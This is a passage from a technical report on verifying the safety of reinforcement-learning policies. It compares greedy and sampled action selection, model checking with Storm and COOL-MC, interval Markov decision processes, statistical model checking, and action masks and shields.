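But a perfect critic could produce the same pattern. The value it assigns to a state is an average over the policy's actions, so a bad action should turn out worse than that average. Suppose left earns 10 and forward earns 0, and the robot chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The correct value of the state is 9, so driving forward falls short by 9 even though the critic has made no mistake. The result does show that unlikely actions often turn out badly, which is enough to explain lower scores.

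The differences can be much larger on levels the agent has not seen. Keshari compared the two rules on 48 PPO agents, six for each of eight ProcGen games, and also measured a policy that chose every action at random.

| Game | Random actions | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
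| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored about five times as much as random play, while the greedy version of the same agents scored less than random play in all six cases. In Fruitbot, the greedy version scored higher than the sampled one in all six cases. No fixed correction can therefore convert sampled scores into greedy scores or the reverse.

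Keshari suggests that a greedy agent may commit to an action that is only slightly more probable than the others and then repeat a failing path, whereas random play would eventually get past the obstacle. Another possible cause is that several of ProcGen's 15 actions have the same effect. If three buttons all move the agent left, each with probability 0.2, the total probability of moving left is 0.6, but the greedy rule still selects a single "up" button with probability 0.25. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The greedy scores in Miner, Heist and Coinrun did not improve, which makes the first explanation more likely but does not prove it.

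Most of these agents had trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount, and their policies were still quite random. The two rules should agree more closely when one action has nearly all the probability, as the similar results for Starpilot suggest. But longer training does not always solve the problem, since Heist agents that trained for 25 million steps still scored below random play on new levels when they acted greedily.

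### Two policies from one network

Q-learning, a value-based method, is designed to improve the greedy policy. Policy-gradient training improves the return of the policy that samples actions, often with an entropy bonus added. Taking the most probable action or the mean instead creates a second policy from the same network, whose return was never measured during training. *Soft Actor-Critic* notes that the mean action does not generally have the highest return.

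Montenegro and colleagues calculate how far apart the two returns can be for continuous actions. Let J_A be the expected return when the agent adds noise with standard deviation σ to each part of its action, and J_D the expected return of the same network without noise. Then

|J_D − J_A| ≤ L√d σ,

where d is the number of values in an action and L limits how fast the return can change as the actions change. With one steering value, L = 10 and σ = 0.2, the returns differ by at most 2. Halving the noise halves this limit, but it also slows learning. In the researchers' guarantees for action noise, the number of samples needed grows with 1/σ² or 1/σ⁴, depending on the assumptions, so half the noise requires 4 or 16 times as many samples.

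The bound is less useful for a robot near a wall. L can be very large, because it grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. The result also assumes that small changes in the action cause only small changes in the return, but a slightly different steering angle can turn a near miss into a collision. The bound does not cover the choice between forward and left, because those actions are discrete.

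The two policies may not be equally safe even when their returns are close. In the colonoscopy experiments, 100 extra contacts with the wall would lower the undiscounted return by only a tenth of the reward for reaching the end.

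## Does a proof about the deterministic policy cover the policy that samples?

No, a proof that the unsafe action u is never the greedy action shows only that a sampling policy chooses u with probability below one half. A robot can pass the check and still choose to drive at a wall in almost half of its decisions. Even a small probability per decision adds up over a run, and a sampled action can take the robot into situations that the proof does not cover.

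### What the greedy check leaves open

If u is not greedy at input x, some action b has π(b | x) > π(u | x). The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so π(u | x) < 1/2. No tighter limit holds in general. For example, if left has probability 0.5, forward 0.499 and right 0.001, the greedy robot always turns left, while the sampling robot drives forward about half the time.

In the other direction, a low enough bound on an action's probability does prove that the greedy policy never selects it. With k actions, the highest probability is at least 1/k, because k numbers below 1/k cannot add up to 1. So if π(u | x) < 1/k, u is not greedy. A proof that forward's probability never exceeds 5% in the box therefore makes a separate greedy check unnecessary. Between 1/k and 1/2, whether u is greedy depends on the probabilities of the other actions. At 0.4, forward is greedy if left and right have 0.3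 each, but not if left has 0.5 and right has 0.1.

The gap widens when several actions are unsafe. Suppose the most probable safe action has probability p, and each of m unsafe actions is less probable than that. Let S be the total probability of the unsafe actions. Then S < mp, and since p is at most 1 − S, we get S < m(1 − S), which rearranges to S < m/(m + 1). For example, if only left is safe, probabilities of 0.34 for left and 0.33 each for forward and right pass the check, yet the robot acts unsafely in 66% of its decisions.

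The proof is more useful for an epsilon-greedy agent, because an agent that passes the check selects the unsafe action u with probability ε/k, however close the Q-values are.

*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for costs. It proves one bound for a policy that takes the highest-scoring action and another for the same policy when it samples. The sampling bound has an extra term of up to h × T ln h, where h is an upper limit on both the number of decisions and the number of actions, and T is a temperature. The network imitates a distribution over actions, and T controls how widely that distribution spreads. The extra term remains even if the imitation is perfect, because the distribution itself includes some worse actions.

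### Small probabilities add up over a run

Suppose the robot makes T decisions facing the obstacle and drives forward with probability p each time, independently of its other draws. It avoids driving forward every time with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so

probability of driving forward at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

The table compares three robots whose networks all output 1 for forward, 3 for left and 2 for right. All three pass the same ranking check.

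| Decisions facing the obstacle | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Sampled from softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% | 61% |
| 50 | 0% | 82% | 99% |

In a real run, p changes with the state, and earlier actions affect later states. But if the probability of an unsafe action is at most δ at every decision, whatever happened before, then the probability of at least one unsafe action in T decisions is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is never more than Tδ. To keep the risk over 1,000 decisions below 1%, δ has to be about 0.00001. For a softmax policy, the sufficient test then requires a logit lead of about 11.5, compared with 4.60 for a 1% limit on a single decision.

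The risk does not always grow this way. If an agent draws its noise only once per run, as with noisy network weights, it makes the same choice whenever it receives the same input, so receiving that input ten times in a run is no riskier than receiving it once.

### Comparing the two policies with a model checker

These calculations assume that the robot keeps facing the obstacle. To find out how often it collides, engineers need a model of the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), describes the probabilistic model checker Storm. Given a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, Storm can compute the probability of ever reaching a collision.

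*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects Storm to trained agents. The engineer supplies a Markov decision process that describes the environment. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the policy to get one action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain because the policy picks a single action in each state.

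Leaving out the other actions saves a lot of memory. On a 10 × 10 grid where an agent must avoid two obstacles, the full model had about 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory. The chain for a trained agent had about 29 million, which Storm could handle.

If a policy gives a probability distribution, COOL-MC uses only the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action with a positive probability. The chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability

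Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all actions a.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the paper's example, an agent in position A chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to position B with probability 0.2 and "down" never leads there, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Gross and Spieker trained one PPO agent for each of three simplified games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and the run ends when it reaches the other side or a car hits it. In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects. In Avoidance, the agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. For comparison, they also checked each game without a policy to find the highest probability that any choice of actions could achieve.

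| Probability measured | Most probable action only | All actions with positive probability | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the other side | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Freeway: turning back after entering the road | 1.0 (21 states) | 1.0 (272 states) | 1.0 (272 states) |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
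| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it takes the most probable action, but is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. A proof that the deterministic policy never collides would be correct, but it would not reveal the collisions that sampling causes.

The two policies agree in the other games, to the precision reported, but the paper does not explain why. The agents may have given one action nearly all the probability, so sampling rarely changed their actions. In Avoidance, the moving obstacles may also cause most of the collisions under either policy. Because the experiment used only one agent per game, it shows that the gap can reach its maximum, but not how common large gaps are.

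The full check takes longer because it covers more states. It took 1,313 seconds for Crazy Climber, compared with 146 for the deterministic version, and 1,325 seconds for Avoidance, compared with 1.5. The check works only for policies without memory in environments with discrete states and actions, so continuous sensor readings require abstraction methods.

Researchers still use COOL-MC with deterministic policies. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applies it to small networks with weights written by a language model. The policy takes the action with the highest output. If that action is unavailable, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. This fallback is part of the selection rule, so the result may not apply to a deployed agent that uses a different fallback.

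### Why "eventually" does not mean "soon"

The Crazy Climber result covers runs of unlimited length. Suppose the agent has at least probability q > 0 of colliding within the next N steps from every state it can reach. It then survives N steps with probability at most 1 − q, and n such periods in a row with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the agent eventually collides with probability 1.

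Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so such a q exists in any game where there are finitely many states, some sequence of actions from each state could cause a collision, and only a collision ends the run. The result of 1.0 may therefore depend more on the rules of the game and the use of softmax than on how well this agent plays. In Freeway, by contrast, reaching the other side ends the run, so the agent can finish before it collides.

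The probability of eventual failure also doesn't show how long the agent is likely to run before failing. If an agent fails with probability p at each decision, independently of the others, the first failure takes 1/p decisions on average. That is about 11 decisions for p = 0.09 and a billion for p = 0.000000001, but both agents eventually fail with probability 1.

Engineers can get a more useful answer by limiting the number of steps, as Gross and Spieker did for Avoidance, or by calculating the expected time to failure. Gross and colleagues report that their agent takes an expected 471 steps to collide on the 10 × 10 grid and 546 on the 11 × 11 grid. For Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker report only the probability that a collision eventually happens, which doesn't show whether the sampling agent typically collides within ten steps or after ten million.

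### Sampling leads to states outside the proof

The state counts in the table suggest another way sampling can fail. In all four checks, the sampling policy could reach as many states as the model without a policy, while the deterministic policy reached between 4% and 25% of them.

A step-wise proof covers only the inputs in its pre-condition, and, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy influences which states it encounters. Suppose the designers verify that the robot never moves forward when there is a wall ahead and plenty of space on both sides. The greedy robot stays in the middle of its corridor, so it only approaches walls under those conditions. The sampling robot sometimes turns right where left would be better. The property permits both turns, but after several right turns the robot may be driving close to the right-hand wall. Its sensor readings are then outside the pre-condition,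 and even its greedy action could be unsafe there.

An action mask that removes the forward action inside the box would not prevent this, because the robot leaves the box through permitted actions. The designers would have to extend the pre-condition to every situation sampling can lead to, or prove that the robot stays inside the box.

Sampling can also be dangerous because the greedy route may pass so close to a hazard that a single random action is unsafe. In a standard teaching example, an agent has to walk past a cliff. Q-learning assumes greedy actions from the next step onwards, so it learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge. The greedy agent never falls, but during training, when it picks a random action with probability ε = 0.1, it occasionally steps over the edge. With four directions to choose from, the probability of this is 2.5% per decision at the edge, or about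 22% over ten such decisions. Sarsa, a similar algorithm whose updates use the actions the agent actually takes, learns a longer route further from the cliff.

### When the deterministic policy is less safe

Switching off the randomness can also make an agent more dangerous. If forward has a probability of 0.4 and left and right have 0.3 each, the sampling robot drives at the wall in 40% of its decisions, while the greedy robot does so every time.

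The greedy robot can pass its check and still be less safe than the sampling robot. Suppose a robot is standing on a track that another vehicle will use after ten more decisions. At each decision, the policy waits with probability 0.6 and leaves with probability 0.4, and the property forbids only driving forward into a wall. The greedy robot waits all ten times and the vehicle hits it. The sampling robot has only about a 0.6% chance of still being on the track when the vehicle arrives.

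Training with a safety constraint does not necessarily remove this problem, because the constraint usually applies to the sampled policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) criticises the traditional approach of meeting constraints only on average, which could produce a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. Suppose a car is allowed to use an average of at most one tank of fuel per trip. With probability 0.45 it takes a route that needs 0.4 tanks, and with probability 0.55 it takes one that needs 1.4 tanks. The average is 0.95 tanks, so the policy meets the constraint, but the car runs out of fuel on 55% of its trips. If it always takes the more probable route, it runs out on every trip.

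Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, study the same gap in a controller for a hybrid truck. The battery has to finish each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% full. Training tests this on sampled runs, but the finished controller acts deterministically. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the researchers prove that

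deterministic violation ≤ average sampled violation + ½CV.

The violation is the distance between the final charge and the permitted range, V is the total variance of the noise over the run, and C is a bound on the curvature of the final charge as a function of the actions. If the final charge depends linearly on the actions, C is zero and the deterministic controller's violation is no larger than the average violation of the sampled runs. Otherwise, the deterministic controller may miss the range even if every sampled run falls inside it.

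For example, suppose the final value is a², where a is a single action, and the target is exactly 1. The policy has a mean of 0 and adds +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every sampled run ends at 1, but the deterministic policy takes a = 0 and ends at 0. Here C = 2 and V = 1, so the formula allows a violation of 1, which equals the actual violation.

The researchers describe how the problem can arise in training. In their earlier method, the penalty for missing the range shrank towards zero as long as the sampled runs met the constraint, while the deterministic controller drifted out of range. They therefore set a minimum penalty. In a representative training run with this change, the deterministic controller finished within the range for all 32 tested trade-offs between fuel use, emissions and wear, on each of six driving cycles. This test result is good evidence that the new method can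 work on this truck model, but the formula alone does not guarantee that the controller will finish within the range.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also analyses what happens to a constrained policy when its randomness is removed. Like the bound by Montenegro and colleagues, its results assume that the expected costs change smoothly with the network's weights or the agent's actions, which may not hold for collisions.

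### What a clean test record shows

If a proof covers a different policy from the one deployed, the designers can test the deployed policy, but the number of test runs can be misleading. When the policy and the environment are both deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every episode is identical, so a thousand episodes without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

This is a practical concern in Atari games. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), almost all games in the standard Atari test environment start in the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome. The paper tests the Brute, an algorithm that records sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found, with occasional random changes. The Brute beat DQN in two of five games. The paper then introduces "sticky actions", which make the game repeat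 the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

| Algorithm and game | Deterministic game | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| The Brute, Asterix | 6,909 | 308 |
| DQN, Asterix | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| The Brute, Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 |
| DQN, Space Invaders | 673 | 687 |

The deterministic tests had rewarded memorised sequences that failed after small disturbances. Varying only the start of each episode helps less, because a deterministic policy that begins with 0 to 30 steps of doing nothing can still produce at most 31 different episodes. According to the paper, such a delay has no effect in Freeway.

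Tests become more informative when the runs are independent, for example because the engineers draw a new starting state or new random actions for each one. (Repeating a run with the same random seed repeats the same draws, so it adds nothing.) The reasoning is then the same as for inputs drawn at random from a box: if each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

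p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is about 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. With 10 clean runs, the exact limit is 26% and the approximation gives 30%. With 1,000 clean runs, both are about 0.3%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a study detected no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of a robot. A test that records only collisions misses every occasion when the robot drove towards an obstacle but stopped in time. If 1,000 clean runs contained ten decisions each, the 0.3% limit on the failure probability applies to a run of ten decisions. In a deployment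 run of 1,000 decisions, with the same risk in every group of ten, that probability could be as high as 26%.

The limit applies only to the selection rule and the conditions that the engineers tested. A thousand greedy runs without a failure don't establish a limit on the failure rate when the robot samples, so the engineers have to repeat the test with sampling switched on. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than one run in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure.

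## How can a policy that samples its actions be verified?

Engineers can calculate an upper bound on the probability that a sampling policy fails within a fixed number of steps, or they can estimate that probability from many simulated runs. The bound holds for every starting state in a region, but so far researchers have calculated it only for small networks and short runs. Simulation works for much larger networks, but the estimate is an average over random runs and holds only with a stated confidence. With either method, engineers must first decide which sources of randomness the probability includes.

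### Chance in the actions, the inputs and the environment

A robot's runs can vary because the policy draws its actions at random, because the starting position and sensor readings vary, or because the environment responds unpredictably, for example when a motor fails. A limit of 1% means something different in each case. Suppose the robot is facing a wall:

- **Actions:** at every input in the box, the robot draws "forward" with a probability of at most 1%.
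- **Inputs:** a greedy robot drives forward at no more than 1% of the inputs in the box, which is the kind of limit that PT-LiRPA gives.
- **Environment:** the robot always selects left, but the motor fails to turn it in 1% of attempts.

None of these limits implies another, but engineers can combine all three. Suppose that, at each decision, the robot selects an unsafe action with probability at most δ and the motor fails with probability at most q. The probability that either happens within T decisions is at most T(δ + q). With δ and q both at 0.1% and 20 decisions, that is 4%. If these limits do not hold for 1% of the starting states, the combined limit rises to 5% for a robot that starts in a random state.

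### From logit bounds to a probability bound

To limit the probability of an unsafe action u over a whole region, the verifier needs to bound the softmax function. The probability of u rises when u's own logit rises and falls when any other logit rises. Suppose the verifier has shown that each logit y(x, a) stays between L(a) and U(a) throughout the region. The probability of u is then highest when u's logit is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds:

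π(u | x) ≤ exp(U(u)) / (exp(U(u)) + Σ exp(L(b))), where the sum runs over every other action b.

For example, let forward's logit lie in [0, 1], left's in [2, 3] and right's in [1, 2]. In the worst case, the logits are 1 for forward, 2 for left and 1 for right, so forward's probability is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.21. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives its lowest possible probability, about 0.04.

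Bacci and Parker use this kind of bound in their 2022 paper, but the printed formula uses 1 minus the lower bound for each of the other actions when it should use the lower bound itself. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied it could get a false guarantee. If forward's upper bound is 1 and the other two actions' lower bounds are −2, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.06 on the probability of choosing forward, when that probability could be as high as 0.91.

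The correct bound can still be too loose. As with the greedy check, bounding the differences between logits can help. Suppose left's logit is always exactly 2 above forward's, and right's is always exactly 1 above forward's. The logits can still cover the same three intervals, but forward's probability is 0.09 everywhere. With three actions, bounding the differences takes six solver runs, the same as bounding each logit separately, but with ten actions it takes 90 runs instead of 20. The softmax bounds by Wei and colleagues are another option, and are tighter than the linear bounds used in earlier work on transformers.

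### Building an interval Markov decision process

Bacci and Parker's method extends these bounds from one decision to k steps. It works only if the policy is the only source of randomness, so the engineers must supply an exact rule for how each action changes the state. The agent must also choose from a discrete set of actions.

The method first treats the region of starting states as a single abstract state, a polyhedron containing infinitely many real states. The engineers fix the directions of its sides in advance. With two variables, such as a ball's height and speed, a rectangle limits each variable separately, while an octagon also limits their sum and difference.

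A mixed-integer solver uses the ReLU switches described earlier to find the highest and lowest value of every logit over each polyhedron. The softmax bounds convert these limits into an interval for each action's probability. In the example, the intervals are about 0.04 to 0.21 for forward, 0.42 to 0.84 for left and 0.11 to 0.47 for right.

For each action, the method then constructs a new polyhedron that contains every state the action could produce. It analyses this polyhedron in the same way and repeats the process until it has covered k steps or reached a failure state.

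The result is an interval Markov decision process, which gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of each transition instead of an exact value. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such models as one way to build a finite abstraction of a system with random dynamics.

A model checker then finds the probabilities that make failure most likely, while keeping each within its interval and their sum equal to 1. Suppose driving forward leads to certain failure, turning right leads to failure with probability at most 0.1, and turning left is safe. In the worst case, the policy drives forward with the maximum probability of 0.21 and turns left with the minimum of 0.42, which leaves 0.37 for turning right. The probability of failure is therefore at most 0.21 + 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.25.

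The model checker repeats this calculation backwards from the end of the run. Let V(s, k) be the bound for abstract state s with k steps left, and let sₐ be the abstract state that action a leads to. V is 1 if s contains a failure state, and 0 if it contains none and no steps are left. Otherwise,

V(s, k) = max over p of Σ p(a) × V(sₐ, k − 1),

where p ranges over all probabilities that fit the intervals and add up to 1.

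The true failure probability can't exceed V. With no steps left, this follows from the definition. With k steps left, every real state in s has action probabilities inside the intervals, and every action leads to a state inside sₐ. So if the bound holds for k − 1 steps, it also holds for k.

### Splitting abstract states

A large polyhedron may contain states where the agent almost always brakes and others where it almost never does. The interval for the probability of braking would then run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and be of little use. Bacci and Parker therefore set a maximum interval width and split any polyhedron whose interval is wider.

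To choose where to cut, the method samples states from the polyhedron and runs the network on them. For each permitted direction, it looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, then uses the best cut overall. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than the maximum width, the method can split the polyhedron without running the slow solver first. The final bounds come from the solver, so an unlucky sample may waste time but cannot make the guarantee false.

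The number of states already grows quickly with the length of a run, and splitting increases it further. With two actions, a run of 20 steps has more than a million action sequences. To limit the growth, the method can merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it. This reduces computation but loosens the bound, because the larger polyhedron may include more dangerous states.

### Results on three control tasks

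Bacci and Parker tested the method on PPO agents with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The table shows the upper bounds on the probability of failure.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, with rectangles | 20 | 0.63 |
| Bouncing ball, with octagons | 20 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 |

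The shape of the polyhedra made a large difference in the bouncing-ball task. Suppose two variables both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The smallest rectangle around these states is the whole square, while an octagon can fit the diagonal strip, which covers 19% of the square. If the failure states lie in a corner away from the strip, the rectangle contains some of them, so the method has to count the rectangle as a failure.

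A high bound therefore doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. In cruise control, the highest bound is 20 times the lowest, and an engineer who had tried only the worst setting might have rejected an acceptable agent. A low bound is more informative, but it covers only the stated number of steps. Even if the pendulum returned to its starting region every six steps, a bound of 0.057 would allow a failure probability of up to 44% over 60 steps.

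### What a bound of 0.0 can mean

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so the bound of 0.0 for the bouncing ball needs an explanation. Perhaps no sequence of 20 actions can cause a failure from any of the starting states. The failure probability would then be exactly zero for any agent, including an untrained one.

A failure probability of 0.0 in a table could also be the result of rounding. Suppose the ball fails only if the agent takes at least five bad actions in 20 steps, each with a probability of at most 1%. There are 15,504 ways to choose five steps out of 20, so the probability of failure is at most 15,504 × 0.01⁵, or about 0.0000016, which would appear as 0.0. The computer can also round a probability to exactly zero during the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, exp(−110) comes out as 0.

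The published figure doesn't show which explanation is right. Engineers can find out by repeating the calculation with an interval of 0 to 1 for every action, which removes all information about the network. If the bound is still zero, the environment alone prevents failure within that time. Gross and Spieker made a similar comparison when they checked their games without a policy.

### Methods that avoid probability intervals

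Bacci and Parker's earlier method, MOSAIC (2020), applies to deterministic policies and models randomness from controller faults rather than sampling. It splits each box of states into parts where the network always selects the same action. The fault model described at the start of this report then gives the exact probability of each outcome, so the result is an ordinary Markov decision process.

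MOSAIC was tested on DQN agents with three hidden layers of 64 units, which had to balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Each action had a 20% chance of running twice by mistake. For runs of seven steps, the pendulum model had up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took about 50 minutes. The cart model had up to about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

MOSAIC gave a bound of zero on the probability of failure for part of the pendulum's starting region. This is less surprising than a zero for a softmax policy, because the agent selects only one action in each state and a fault can only repeat that action. Each starting state therefore leads to at most 2⁷ = 128 different runs. If none of them fails, the probability of failure is exactly zero, even though other actions could have caused a failure.

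A fault model could also describe epsilon-greedy selection by treating the random actions as faults, although Bacci and Parker did not test this. Softmax sampling doesn't fit this model because its probabilities change from state to state, whereas a fault model's probabilities depend only on the selected action.

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the continuous state space into a finite number of units before training, and train the network on the units instead of the exact states. All states in a unit then get the same action probabilities, so the verifier can run the network once per unit and read off the probabilities. It doesn't need to use intervals, bound any logits or analyse the network's internal structure.

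The reported bounds are tighter and cover longer runs than those from the leading earlier method. However, the approach can't verify an agent already trained on exact states, and an agent that can't distinguish between states in the same unit may perform worse. The deployed robot must also convert its sensor readings into the same units, because the proof doesn't cover a network that receives the exact readings.

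### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking replaces the calculation with simulated runs. A program checks each run against the safety property and uses the results to estimate the probability of failure and the likely error in that estimate. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes one version, Deep Statistical Model Checking, which runs the network to get an action at each step and uses a formal model of the environment to determine what happens next. This method doesn't require information about the network's internals, so the network's size affects only how long the runs take.

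A single test can cover actions, starting states and motor faults together, but it covers only those that the simulation draws at random.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use the method to train controllers for a pole on a cart and a four-rotor drone. Each policy gives a single action for each state instead of sampling one, so the randomness comes from the starting states and disturbances. They set both the tolerated failure probability and the probability of a wrong guarantee at 1%. By the formula for clean runs given earlier, 459 independent runs without a failure are enough.

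Training and testing alternate. If a test finds a failure, the researchers add that run to the training set, train the controller further and restart the test. Once a controller passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat the process. The final regions were 6.14 times as large for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone as those that a standard mathematical method had certified. The cart has four state variables and the drone has 12, so if these figures compare volumes, as the paper's objective suggests, both regions are about 57% wider in each direction on average.

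Repeating the test makes a wrong guarantee more likely. A controller that fails too often has up to a 1% chance of passing each time, so over 20 independent attempts the chance of accepting such a controller could reach 18%. Testing the finished controller once more on new runs, and accepting it only if it passes, restores the 1% limit.

The guarantee also depends on the simulator. Controllers from the first stage of training had passed the test for the smaller region, but one failed to stabilise the real cart, and neither first-stage drone controller completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Controllers from the final stage did better in both cases, which is some evidence that a larger verified region makes a controller more reliable outside the simulator.

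Finally, the guarantee is an average over starting states. An average failure probability of 1% allows the robot to fail every time from 1% of the region, and a robot that always starts from the same charging station could be starting in that 1%. Bacci and Parker's bounds avoid this problem because they apply to each starting state separately.

### Assumptions, guarantees and network size

| Method | Source of chance | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Network size |
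|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval Markov decision process | Sampled actions | Exact rule for the environment, ReLU network, separate actions | Upper bound for every starting state, within k steps | Tested with two layers of up to 64 units |
| MOSAIC | Faulty actions | Deterministic policy, exact rule for the environment, known fault probabilities | Upper bound for every starting state, within k steps | Tested with three layers of 64 units |
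| Abstract training | Sampled actions | Agent trained and deployed on the same finite units | Upper bound on the probability of being unsafe | Runs the network without analysing its structure |
| Statistical model checking | Whatever the simulation draws at random | Realistic simulator, independent runs | Upper bound on the average failure probability, with a stated confidence | Any network that runs fast enough |

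The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of steps, the size of the starting region and the environment, so the tested sizes are not strict limits. Marzari and colleagues report that verification over several steps has no standard benchmarks, so nobody can yet rank these methods fairly. They also list rare failures over long runs as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

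For a small network, engineers can use both approaches. Suppose the interval method gives a bound of 0.62, but 459 simulated runs with sampling switched on produce no failure. With 99% confidence, the average failure probability is then at most 1%, so the high bound is probably due to loose intervals or a small group of dangerous starting states. Splitting the starting region and bounding each part separately can help show which.

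## Can unsafe actions be ruled out during exploration too?

Unsafe actions can be ruled out during exploration if designers apply the guarantee to the selection rule rather than the network. A proof about a network's outputs may no longer hold after the next training update, which changes the weights, and exploration deliberately includes actions that the network ranks low. A component that removes or replaces unsafe actions avoids both problems, because it works whatever the network outputs and whether the agent takes the greedy action, uses epsilon-greedy or samples. But it needs a correct rule for which actions are unsafe in each state.

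*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods into three groups. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose any action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Projection moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action.

### Action masks

An action mask sets the logit of every unsafe action to minus infinity before the softmax. Take the robot facing a wall, with logits of 1 for forward, 3 for left and 2 for right. Forward's exponential becomes 0, while left and right keep theirs, 20.09 and 7.39. Dividing by the new sum gives left a probability of about 0.73 and right 0.27. This is the same as dividing each safe action's old probability by the total for all safe actions:

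π_mask(a | x) = π(a | x) / Σ π(b | x), where the sum runs over every safe action b.

Forward now has a probability of exactly zero.

The mask also changes the gradient. If the masked robot draws left with an advantage of 1, the gradient is +0.27 for left's logit, −0.27 for right's and 0 for forward's. Without the mask, the values were +0.33, −0.24 and −0.09. So the robot's decisions at the wall no longer change forward's logit there.

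The training code has to use the masked probabilities throughout, because PPO's update depends on the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. If the program stored the probability of left with the mask (0.73) but recalculated it without the mask (0.67), the ratio would be 0.91 before the network had changed.

With the mask, an epsilon-greedy agent picks a safe action uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the safe action with the highest value. With ε = 0.1, the robot turns left 95% of the time and right 5%, and it never drives forward.

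Krasowski and colleagues explain that Q-learning needs the same restriction in its updates. The learning error becomes

r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a), where the maximum runs only over actions a′ that are safe in the next state x′.

Suppose that in the next state the network's value estimates are 3 for left, 2 for right and 10 for forward, and that forward is unsafe there. The robot never drives forward at walls, so experience cannot correct the estimate of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, an update that takes the maximum over all actions would have a target of 9 instead of the correct 2.7, which uses only the safe actions.

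### Shields that act after selection

A mask is a shield that acts before the agent selects an action. A shield can also act after selection, checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. The replacement can be a random safe action or the output of a simple backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

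All these designs keep the robot from driving forward, but they divide forward's 9% differently:

| Selection rule | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without a shield | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Random safe replacement | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Backup controller that turns left | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

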